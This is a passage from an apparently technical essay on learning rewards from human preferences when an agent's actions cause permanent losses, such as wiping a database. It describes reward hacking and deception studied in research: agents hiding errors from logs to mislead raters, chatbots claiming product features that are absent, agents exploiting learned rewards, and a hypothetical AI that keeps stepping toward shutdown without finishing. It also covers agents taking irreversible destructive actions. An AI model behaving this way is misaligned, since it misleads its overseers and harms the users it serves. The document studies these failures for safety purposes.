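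In the six-state example these averages differ. Of many newly installed agents, 80% will end up averaging 0.9 and the rest 0.25, so the overall average is 0.77. A company that runs just one agent will average either 0.9 or 0.25 in the long run.

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. A robot that always goes through the crowd makes 99 deliveries on average before somebody destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

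The paper also proves that a process with one closed class and no fixed cycle has asymptotically ergodic rewards, meaning that the two averages eventually agree, though they may differ at first. The accident variant meets this weaker standard. At step 100, the average over many careful agents is still about 0.9, but it later falls to 0, which is also the average of any single endless run. The robot that always takes the direct route meets the standard too, because being destroyed is its only closed class. Proving that rewards are asymptotically ergodic therefore does not rule out permanent destruction.

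Rewards can also fail to be ergodic when nothing is permanently lost. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes a coin-toss game in which an agent starts with 100, gains 50% of its stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. If it stakes everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run its wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss.

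A standard learning algorithm that could choose its stake ended with a median wealth of 0.00025 after 1,000 tosses. Training it on the logarithm of its wealth instead raised the median to 5,645. Any sum in this game can grow back, so looking for states the agent cannot escape would not reveal the problem. For quantities that grow or shrink by percentages, such as money, an auditor should look at typical runs as well as the mean.

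### How resets hide permanent damage

Agents often train in episodes, and a program resets the environment after each one. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that such training has a unique stationary distribution under every policy. Huang treats the reset as an ordinary transition, which turns an endless series of episodes into a single process. The proof requires that every episode start in the same way, whatever the agent did before, and that episodes have a finite average length. The agent can then get from any state it visits to any other by finishing the current episode and reaching the other state in the next.

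In the backup example, suppose a training program restores the data one step after each loss. An agent that always takes the shortcut earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, for an average of 2.5 per step. A careful agent earns 1 per step. After release, nothing restores the data, so the first agent's average falls to 0 while the careful agent still earns 1. A developer who compared rewards per step during training would choose the first agent, even though it does worse after release.

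Comparing totals per episode helps in this case. If each episode ends when the data are lost or after 100 steps, the shortcut agent earns 5 per episode and the careful agent earns 100. But an agent that can see the step count earns 104 by taking 99 careful steps and then wiping the data.

Huang distinguishes the task, which ends, from the learning environment, which restarts it. An auditor should make the same distinction. Before counting closed classes, the auditor should delete every transition that the training program causes, except restarts that somebody will still perform after release.

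Theorists usually assume that tasks without episodes are ergodic. Huang doubts that this is reasonable, because an ergodic process keeps returning to certain states, which makes it an episodic task whose episodes end at those returns. A truly continuous task could not be ergodic. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that algorithms developed with resets available can perform poorly without them.

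### Estimating reversibility from recorded behaviour

When an environment has too many states to list, as a computer desktop or a busy kitchen does, reversibility can be estimated from recordings. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, do this without labeled actions by training a classifier to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If two observations always occur in the same order, an irreversible action probably lies between them. If either order is equally likely, the agent can probably go back and forth between them.

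An action's score is the estimated probability that the state after the action comes later in a run than the state before it. A score near 1 suggests that the action is irreversible, and a score near 0.5 suggests that it is reversible. In recordings of the original backup example, Ruined always comes after Intact, so the shortcut scores 1.

This method can misclassify an action as irreversible just because the agent never reverses it. For example, if an agent often moves files to the recycle bin but never takes them out, the observations always come in the same order, so the move looks irreversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, warn that agents with rigid habits can cause errors in either direction, and that comparing only observations close together in time can miss slow recoveries.

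Destructive actions can also look reversible. If deleting a backup changes nothing on the screen, the classifier cannot put the observations in order. And if the recordings continue across resets, intact data will appear after ruined data as often as before it.

Sorstkins and colleagues propose a simpler estimate. After each action, a program waits up to K steps to see whether the agent returns to its previous state, and keeps a running average of the results for each state and action. With enough data, this average approaches the probability of returning within K steps. In the accident variant, a careful step would score 0.999 and the shortcut 0.

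This estimate also depends on the agent's habits, because it counts an agent that could return but doesn't as unable to return. If K is too small, slow recoveries count as failures. If the program keeps waiting through a reset, the reset counts as a recovery. Even with a score of 0.999, an agent that takes the step thousands of times will almost certainly lose the data.

Sorstkins and colleagues use the estimate as a penalty and also return the agent to its previous state after a sufficiently bad step. In a simulated cliff-walking task, this combination reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Their tests showed that most of the benefit came from undoing bad steps, which is always possible in a simulator but requires a saved copy in a live database.

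### Reversibility classes for agents' tools

Language-model agents often act through software tools, which developers can at least list. In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi propose five reversibility classes for tool calls and suggest a rule for each.

| Class | Condition | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
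| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

The class can depend on the details of a call, and unknown calls default to R4. Sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the agent can delete it later, because people may already have read it. A change to a private file can become R1 if the agent saves a copy first.

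Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, 333 of them R0 and 115 R4. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Sufi agreed with 75, placed 67 tools in a higher class and placed six in a lower one. The disagreements show that the definitions leave a lot to judgment, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change, though the review was not an independent test of accuracy.

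Their experiments found several ways in which a label can be wrong:

- **Hidden state.** They had labelled the command that saves changes in Git, a version-control program, as R1. When they used it in the middle of combining two versions of a project, the documented undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.
- **Later work.** Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits.
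- **Different software.** Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.
- **Too much caution.** They had labelled a database command R4, but they could reverse its changes if they had saved the old values first.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each tool call before allowing it. A person first lists which tools can reverse which others and scores how completely each does so, from 0 to 1. The program then looks for a sequence of tools that would undo the proposed call, and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the tests, it blocked calls that scored below 0.80.

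Kang and colleagues stress that finding such a sequence does not prove that it would work. The version they tested also checks conditions against the state before the call, without simulating the state after it. In the backup example, a backup exists before the shortcut, so restoring from it looks possible. The program could then approve the call that destroys the backup, unless whoever wrote the rules marked the shortcut as irreversible.

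Labelling calls one at a time can also miss damage done in two steps. An agent can restore a deleted backup while the data exist, by copying them again, and can restore deleted data while the backup exists. If it deletes the backup and then the data, and the second call is labelled as if the backup still existed, both calls look restorable but the data are gone. An auditor can catch this by listing the four possible states, according to whether the data and the backup exist, and noting that the agent cannot leave the state where neither exists.

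## What is learned when the effects do not fade

The Alignment Theorem does not cover a rater who correctly sees that a loss is permanent and avoidable. With such a rater, a learner can fail in four ways: it can find no scores that fit the choices, find scores that fit but leave out the loss, find scores that include the loss but not its size, or mistake the rater's forecast for a reward. The first three derivations below are original, as are the applications of the fourth to the backup example and to a budget. They apply published definitions to cases that the papers do not work out.

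### No finite score fits the choices

Suppose the rater expects careful steps for as long as the data survive. This rater compares endless futures as the theorem does, so the higher long-run average wins and total reward breaks ties. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return looks for a reward c for a careful step, a reward s for the shortcut, and forecasts V(Intact) and V(Ruined). No such numbers exist:

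1. Clips that end in Ruined all lead to a long-run average of 0, so their total reward decides. Taking the shortcut at once earns 5, and taking a careful step first earns 6. The rater prefers the second clip, so c must be positive.
2. A clip may also contain no steps and just show the state Intact. The rater prefers it to any clip that ends in Ruined, because its future averages 1 per step. V(Intact) must therefore exceed nc + s + V(Ruined), where n is the number of careful steps before the shortcut.
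3. This must hold for every n. Since c is positive, the sum grows without limit, and no finite V(Intact) stays above it.

Suppose the learner infers the true rewards, with V(Ruined) = 0 and V(Intact) = 1,000. A clip of 996 careful steps followed by the shortcut scores 1,001, so the learner wrongly predicts that the rater will choose it over Intact. Raising V(Intact) only moves the error to longer clips.

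Even preferences between very short clips require conflicting values of c. A clip with one careful step and a clip with none both continue as the same endless run of careful steps, so the rater is indifferent between them, which requires c = 0. But c must be positive to explain why adding a careful step before the shortcut is an improvement.

This rater's preferences are coherent. Rewards of 1, 5 and 0 describe them correctly for endless futures, where one total can exceed another by an infinite amount. The problem arises only when the learner has to give each clip a finite score.

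Developers may never notice the problem, because training programs usually compare clips of equal length. The true rewards rank every such pair correctly as long as the forecast for Intact exceeds the forecast for Ruined by more than 4. Raters who discount the future don't cause the problem either. At a discount factor of 0.99, n careful steps followed by the shortcut are worth 100 − 95 × 0.99^n, which is always less than the 100 that Intact is worth. If each careful step carries a 0.001 chance of an accident, a forecast of 1,000 is correct. A rater who expects the data to last 1,000 steps on average should prefer 996 steps that have already gone well, plus the shortcut.

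### Preferences that no single reward can express

An agent can still have a best policy when no reward function fits. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences between probability distributions over complete runs of a fixed length. Two properties matter most:

- **Consistency:** if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the order.
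- **Interpolation:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A best policy provably exists whenever the preferences rank all options without cycles and are consistent. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a reward function whose expected total reproduces the preferences also requires interpolation and a stricter form of consistency. Some preferences therefore have a best policy but no such reward function.

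The rater who weighs an unlimited future has preferences of this kind. Let A be starting in Ruined, B taking the shortcut, and C taking careful steps forever. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C has a positive long-run average, so the rater prefers it to B. A mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is worse than B. No mixture ties with B, so interpolation fails. In one of the examples that Colaço Carr and colleagues give, a second quantity likewise counts only when two options tie on the first. In another, a plan with any chance of an unacceptable event ranks below every plan with no such chance.

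Their proof covers only runs of limited length and does not show how to learn such preferences from choices. They also show why consistency matters with a case in which the preferences rank every option but no policy is best. In that case, an action is good when the agent is certain to be on one branch but bad when another branch was possible.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) replace the single number with two that the agent compares in order. They prove that this works when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan, a case where interpolation fails. The first number is minus the probability of disaster. The second, which only breaks ties, is the expected reward from runs that avoid disaster. The shortcut gets −1 for the first number and careful steps get 0, so the agent prefers careful steps whatever reward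 they earn.

Such an agent would give up any amount of work to reduce risk even slightly. If careful steps carried a 0.001 chance of an accident and the agent could pause the database at no risk, it would keep the database paused forever. It also places no value on work done before a disaster that is certain to happen, whereas the rater in the backup example values careful steps taken before the shortcut.

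Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice, and they offer no new training algorithm. They prove that one fixed policy can be best from every starting state, but the proof requires discounting both numbers, and their safety score does not discount the first. If a developer adds that discount, a late disaster counts for less than an early one.

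### When ruin becomes the new normal

A rater may judge events against what is usual at the time. While the data exist, the usual reward is 1 per step. Once they are gone it is 0, and a step that earns 0 looks perfectly normal. The rater's scores for the two ten-step clips are then:

| | Careful clip | Shortcut clip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward above normal in the clip | 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 9 × (1 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 4 |
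| Forecast, measured against the normal level after the clip | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 4 |

The rater picks the shortcut clip 98% of the time. If the rater instead judges the whole clip by the level that follows it, the careful clip scores 10 − 10 = 0 and the shortcut clip scores 14 − 0 = 14, so the rater prefers the shortcut even more strongly.

A learner can fit the choices in the table perfectly by inferring a reward of 0 for a careful step, 4 for the shortcut and 0 for a step in Ruined, with both forecasts at 0. At any discount factor, an agent trained on these rewards takes the shortcut on its first step, because careful steps are worth nothing however many it takes. With the true rewards, any discount factor above 0.8 would have prevented this.

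This error does not arise in the Alignment Theorem, because every clip leads to the same average reward. With two closed classes, no choice of average works. If we subtract 1 from every reward after both clips, the future in Ruined totals minus infinity. If we subtract 0, the future in Intact totals plus infinity. If we subtract each state's own average, both futures total zero, and the loss from ending up in Ruined disappears.

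When there are several closed classes, textbook formulas for relative value use each state's own average, so a developer who simulates raters with these formulas will build in the error. Checking how well the learner predicts new choices won't reveal the error, since the predictions are correct. A better check is to show raters a careful step in Intact next to a step in Ruined. Raters who have accepted ruin as normal are indifferent between the two, while raters who still count the loss prefer the careful step.

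### One-sided choices hide the size of a loss

Now suppose the rater has a finite forecast V for Intact and 0 for Ruined. The careful clip scores 10 + V and the shortcut clip scores 14, so the gap is V − 4. Once V is fairly large, the rater nearly always picks the careful clip, and increasing V further hardly changes the data.

The size of V matters when the agent can gamble. Suppose a third action earns 5 but has a 1% chance of wiping both the data and the backup. It earns 4 more than a careful step and loses 1% of V on average, so taking it once is worthwhile only if V is below 400.

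| Forecast for Intact | Chance of choosing the shortcut clip | The same, if 10% of answers are random | Take the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 5.2% | Yes |
| 50 | about 1 in 10^20 | 5.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | less than 1 in 10^432 | 5.0% | No |

A million comparisons would look the same at 50 and at 1,000, although the right decision differs. If answers are random, even distinguishing a forecast of 10 from an infinitely large one would take about 38,000 answers about this pair.

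*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in agents trained on nine video games from comparisons and expert demonstrations. Comparing a reward of 10 with 11 gives the same label as comparing 10 with 100. To learn the difference, the learner needs pairs that involve the rewards in between. The training program also penalised large predicted rewards and rescaled all rewards to a fixed spread. Settings like these determine how bad a loss is in the learned reward when the labels don't.

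In the game Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that must surface for air, but it never learned to surface in any version of the experiment. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty. The agent more than offset this penalty by shooting enemies for longer instead of surfacing. The comparisons also did not convey how much more the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting.

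In the backup example, longer clips supply the missing comparisons. A clip with one careful step scores 1 + V, and a clip with n careful steps and then the shortcut scores n + 5. The rater is equally likely to choose either when n = V − 4. To find that point, someone has to watch 46 careful steps if V is 50 and 996 if V is 1,000, and a rater who weighs an unlimited future never reaches it.

Economists usually measure the strength of a preference with lotteries. Marklund and Van Roy instead mix outcomes over time. Their proof compares a long clip that repeats one step with an equally long clip in which each step is either the best or the worst, chosen at random. If the two clips are equally good when the best step is chosen 30% of the time, the repeated step's reward lies 30% of the way from worst to best.

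This works for rewards that the agent can collect in any order, but nobody can mix Intact and Ruined this way, because the agent never leaves Ruined. If a developer spliced together a clip that alternated between them, a rater who saw the data come back would reasonably conclude that the loss was temporary. Losing access to a database 1% of the time is also much less serious than a 1% chance of losing it forever. The alternative is to ask raters about gambles directly.

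Near-certain choices also affect how much data a learner needs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one language model response is often almost certain to be preferred over another, which under the logistic model implies a very large difference in reward. In earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this growth. But no algorithm can tell two forecasts apart if they predict the same answers to every question it asks.

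A learner that recovers the rewards correctly can ignore the rater's forecast and plan for itself. Its behavior then depends on the discount factor the designer chooses. The agent refuses the gamble only if the factor is above about 0.9975. At 0.99 it rejects the shortcut but takes the 1% gamble every time, so the data last 100 steps on average.

### When the learner mistakes a forecast for a reward

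The fourth failure occurs when raters look ahead but the learner assumes they count only the rewards in the clip. Marklund and colleagues call the result conflation. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. Here r is the true reward and V\* is the relative value under the best policy. The constants only change the unit and the zero point. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent earns reward just for being in a promising state.

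In their three-state example with the stepping stone, again with a goal reward of 20 and a one in fifteen chance of leaving the common state, the best policy spends 15/17 of its time in the common state and 1/17 in each of the others. Setting the common state's relative value to 0 gives:

| State | True reward | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
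| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The stepping stone is valuable because the goal is one step away. If the learner treats relative values as rewards, an agent that stays on the stone collects 16.8 per step, while one that keeps cycling through all three states averages 2.1. The agent therefore stays on the stone, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

Even a little conflation can make the learned reward higher for staying on the stone than for going round. At β = 0.13, staying earns 1.31 per step and going round earns 1.24. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation produces the worst policy if the goal reward is large enough and the agent rarely gets to leave the common state. For β = 0.1, a goal reward above 900 and a chance of leaving below one in thirty are sufficient. They also prove that with complete conflation the goal reward can be much smaller. It need only exceed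 about 1.08 when the chance of leaving is one in fifteen.

They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. Some states earn a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Others are easy to revisit and valuable because of what they lead to, but earn less reward than average. Their theorems about the worst policy cover only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems.

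### Why the same mistake protects a backup and hoards a budget

The formal definition does not fit the backup example either. Ruined falls behind the best average of 1 by 1 at every step forever, so its relative value is minus infinity. But the same mistake can occur with finite forecasts. Suppose the rater gives Intact a value of 100 and Ruined a value of 0, and compares one-step clips. A careful step scores 1 + 100 = 101, the shortcut scores 5, and a step in Ruined scores 0. A learner that assumes partial return mistakes these scores for rewards. The resulting agent always takes careful steps, even if it maximizes only the next reward, so in this case the mistake protects the data.

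It has the opposite effect when the agent ought to use something up. Suppose an agent can spend its budget once, on a purchase worth 20, and nothing more happens after the purchase. Each step of waiting costs 1, so the agent should spend the money immediately. If it waits, the rater expects it to spend on the next step, so still having the money is worth 20.

| Step | True reward | Forecast of what follows | Rater's score |
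|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 | 20 | 19 |
| Spend | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Any step after spending | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rater prefers spending on the irreversible purchase to waiting 73% of the time. A learner that assumes these preferences reflect partial return treats the values in the last column as rewards. The agent can then collect 20 once by spending or 19 at every step by waiting, so it waits forever unless its discount factor is below 0.05. Its true reward from waiting averages −1 per step.

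Both the data and the budget are valuable and easy to keep, but the agent earns reward from the data while it keeps them and from the budget only when it gives it up. Until then, holding the budget earns the agent less than the average reward. An auditor should therefore test an agent on irreversible actions that it ought to take as well as on those it ought to avoid. An agent that never deletes a backup may have learned that backups matter, or it may just be reluctant to leave any state that raters consider promising.

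The bootstrapped return can work for the budget because the rater expects the money to be gone soon after any clip. The long-run average is therefore 0 in every case, and the wash-out assumption holds. With enough varied clips, the learner recovers the true rewards and the agent spends the money.

Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that avoid a desirable ending in similar ways. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It first asks patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward counts each short success, the therapist can keep earning reward by repeating the easy exercises. A cured patient would leave, and the rewards would stop. In the other, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward counts steps towards shutdown. The system then has an incentive to keep taking such steps and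 never finish.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent stopped at the top of a ladder. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to conflation. They explain that the learned reward was high where the agent was about to make progress, and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely. Van Roy uses the same case in a lecture and credits it to Christiano and colleagues, but it comes from later work by Ibarz and colleagues, who added the game to the set Christiano's team had used.

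The case is weaker evidence about human forecasts than it first appears. In most of the experiments, a program labelled the clips by comparing game points, without forecasting anything. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such loopholes partly to poor timing, because a reward model trained on 1.7-second clips can match the game well over long periods but give reward slightly too early or too late. Some runs also automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's, which could have rewarded steps on the way to a goal.

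In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters evidently considered the future even though they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths did not reduce the score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents repeated fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

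Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when it was frozen and used to train a new agent. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the predicted reward then rose while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, raters or the labelling program could mark down the bad behaviour once it became common, and the learner corrected the reward. Continued labelling could also correct an agent that hoards a budget, since the money is still there when somebody notices, but it cannot restore a database that the agent has already wiped.

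## How people judge lasting side effects, and how to ask them

Raters have to give a low rating to a shortcut that wipes a database before an agent takes it for real, because further labelling cannot restore the data. Whether they do depends on how far they think beyond the end of the clip, what they can see and what question they are asked. Few experiments have directly tested how people judge permanent harm. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects such as delivery routes and shopping advice, so it applies only partly.

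### Whether raters look past the end of a clip

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. The van also lost 1 or 2 with each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The team excluded people who had misunderstood the task or were not attentive enough, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

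To separate the effect of a clip's ending from the effect of its rewards, the team grouped pairs of clips by the difference in their partial returns. Within these groups, raters still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. The rank correlation was around 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So people consider where a clip leaves the agent, even without being asked.

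The effect is modest, however. A model based on cumulative advantage typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choice a rater actually made, compared with 54% for a model based on partial return and 50% for a coin toss.

These raters also had an easier job than people judging a database agent. They had practised the game and knew the penalty for every event, and any clip that showed a collision with a sheep also included the penalty for it. The team discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That makes sense in a test of feedback models, but someone auditing a real training set should count such raters, because they show how often people accept an irreversible loss.

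### How training and wording shift the answers

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways to make raters follow whichever feedback model the learner assumes. It uses a similar delivery game and compares each group with a control group. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant shift.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards cumulative advantage |
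|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

Showing the score works only if somebody already knows the true rewards, which in practice the learner is still trying to find. Teaching is feasible, but what people learned about cumulative advantage did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Still, untrained raters' preferences in the second game fitted cumulative advantage better than trained raters' preferences fitted partial return, so people seem to lean towards looking ahead without any help.

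In the experiment that was easiest to run, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their answers shifted slightly towards partial return. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their answers did not shift significantly towards cumulative advantage.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping this would make raters add the value of the final position to the rewards in the clip. Answers did not shift significantly towards that model, but they did shift significantly towards cumulative advantage. Because the groups were so small, a developer should test a question on their own raters before relying on it.

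In the backup example, asking raters about immediate outcomes encourages them to choose the shortcut clip. That question is right if the learner uses the answers only to infer rewards and does its own planning with a model in which the loss is permanent. It is dangerous if the agent learns to do whatever raters prefer.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rater who judges an agent straight away has to predict the consequences, and the agent can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

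In the human study, 200 people shopped for products whose features they could not see. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could question a chatbot before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with simulated hindsight.

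| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one served its users much worse. In the training experiments, chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that products did not have. A large language model gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Simulated shoppers scored −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. For one chatbot, the average score was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with simulated hindsight.

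This is good evidence that learning the outcome changes people's ratings, but the outcomes were simple. They arrived within minutes, could be described in one sentence and could be reversed by returning the product. People who bought nothing got no further information, so their second rating could not show that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Raters would likewise miss the harm done by an agent that hoards a budget, because they would not see what the money could have bought.

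Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases, falling in 32.

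Of the five qualities the team compared, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence after five tests. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, so few are likely to have had lasting consequences. But one participant described a correction that came too late to help. This person had relied on a chatbot and confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy. After everyone had received the email, a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed.

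Raters who know the outcome may still give too little weight to how long it lasts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. If raters neglect duration in this way, they may give similar scores to an hour's outage and a permanent loss that look the same on the screen.

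People also tend to give later events less weight, and a rater who discounts the future steeply enough prefers the shortcut even when they know the data can't be recovered.

Delay may even soften judgments of permanent outcomes. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Some could swap it during the next few days, and others had to decide for good. Those who could not swap came to like their print more, which other students failed to predict. If people adapt to permanent losses in the same way, a rater who has got used to life without the database may give the learner too mild a judgment of its destruction.

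The students chose between two things they liked, and the people in the cold-water experiment judged their own pain. A paid rater, by contrast, looks at a stranger's data on a screen and may never feel the loss. These findings can help identify which errors to test for, but not how large they will be.

### What people tolerate and how they want damage repaired

Many people accept some side effects. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a survey for which researchers screened 500 people online and invited 300 to the main part. About 77% of respondents would tolerate side effects from a household robot when safety was not at stake, and 88% would tolerate milder side effects from a self-driving car. Respondents still preferred as few side effects as possible.

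These answers concern severity, not permanence. If a robot leaves a puddle or scratches an antique table, people may consider either effect mild, but only the scratch is permanent. A designer who wants to know which permanent effects people accept has to ask about permanence separately.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what people want after an agent has caused damage. They recruited 230 people with programming skills and showed them written scenarios, each with two plans for putting things right. The raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, then chose the one they would want the agent to carry out, which produced 1,130 comparisons.

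With the other scores held equal, an extra point for speed raised a plan's odds of winning by about 29%, and an extra point for focus by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. Preventing a repeat of the harm and avoiding new harm during the repair had no clear effect.

An agent trained on such choices may learn to prefer quick, narrow repairs, which is risky when a repair cannot be undone. For example, reinstalling a system can overwrite deleted files that a specialist could still have recovered. The study's questions did not directly cover this risk. Its "long-term resolution" score measured whether a plan would prevent the harm from happening again, so it is weak evidence of whether the plan would recover what was lost.

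The raters also disagreed a great deal. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. Hurried or confused raters could produce the same figure, so a developer should ask some people the same question twice before choosing an explanation. If the disagreement is real, a single reward model averages the preferences of people who care about permanent loss with those of people who mainly want a fast fix.

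### Harm that happens out of view

Raters cannot penalize damage they do not know about, and deleting a backup often changes nothing on the screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what an agent learns when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. If raters treat a log without errors as a sign that the installation went well, training rewards the assistant for hiding its errors.

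In this model, the rater looks at the log, forms a belief about what really happened and scores the behaviour by the return they expect under that belief. The learner wrongly assumes the rater saw everything. With unlimited data, training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

Suppose a policy that looks best is not truly the best, and compare it with a truly best policy that does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of two faults, provided the same behaviour always produces the same log:

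- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy by more, on average, and it looks better to them as a result of what they cannot see.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy by less, but its true return is lower, because the agent pays too much to make a good impression.

Both can occur in the backup example. Suppose the log shows only "job finished" after the shortcut, and the rater believes with probability q that the data survived. If having the data intact is worth 100 from then on, the rater scores the shortcut 5 + 100q and a visible careful step 1 + 100 = 101. If q is above 0.96, the rater prefers the shortcut and the agent learns to take it. The shortcut's true score is 5, so the rater overestimates it by more than 96.

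A suspicious rater causes overjustification. Suppose an ordinary careful step is worth 1 and intact data are worth 100. If the rater is only 95% sure that the data are intact after the step, the rater scores it 1 + 95 = 96. A full report proving that they are intact raises the score to 101, minus whatever writing the report subtracts. If that is 4, the agent scores 97 with the report and will therefore write it, even though the step and report together lose 3 each time.

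A learner that knows what raters believe can sometimes partly correct for this. Suppose no log ever shows whether a backup exists, and raters always think that one is 90% likely. Lowering the value of outcomes with a backup by 1 and raising the value of outcomes without one by 9 leaves the rater's expected score unchanged, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9, so the predicted choices also stay the same. Repeating this change eventually gives a reward function that fits the data perfectly but rewards the agent for deleting the backup. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity", and more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove it.

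Lang and colleagues also tested two installation tasks with simulated raters, using two settings for each. A learner that took the raters' beliefs into account found the best policy in three of the four cases, while an ordinary learner found it in none. In one of the three successes, the data had left the answer ambiguous, and they attributed the result to luck.

### A procedure for asking about lasting harm

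The evidence suggests the following steps, although none of these studies tests them together.

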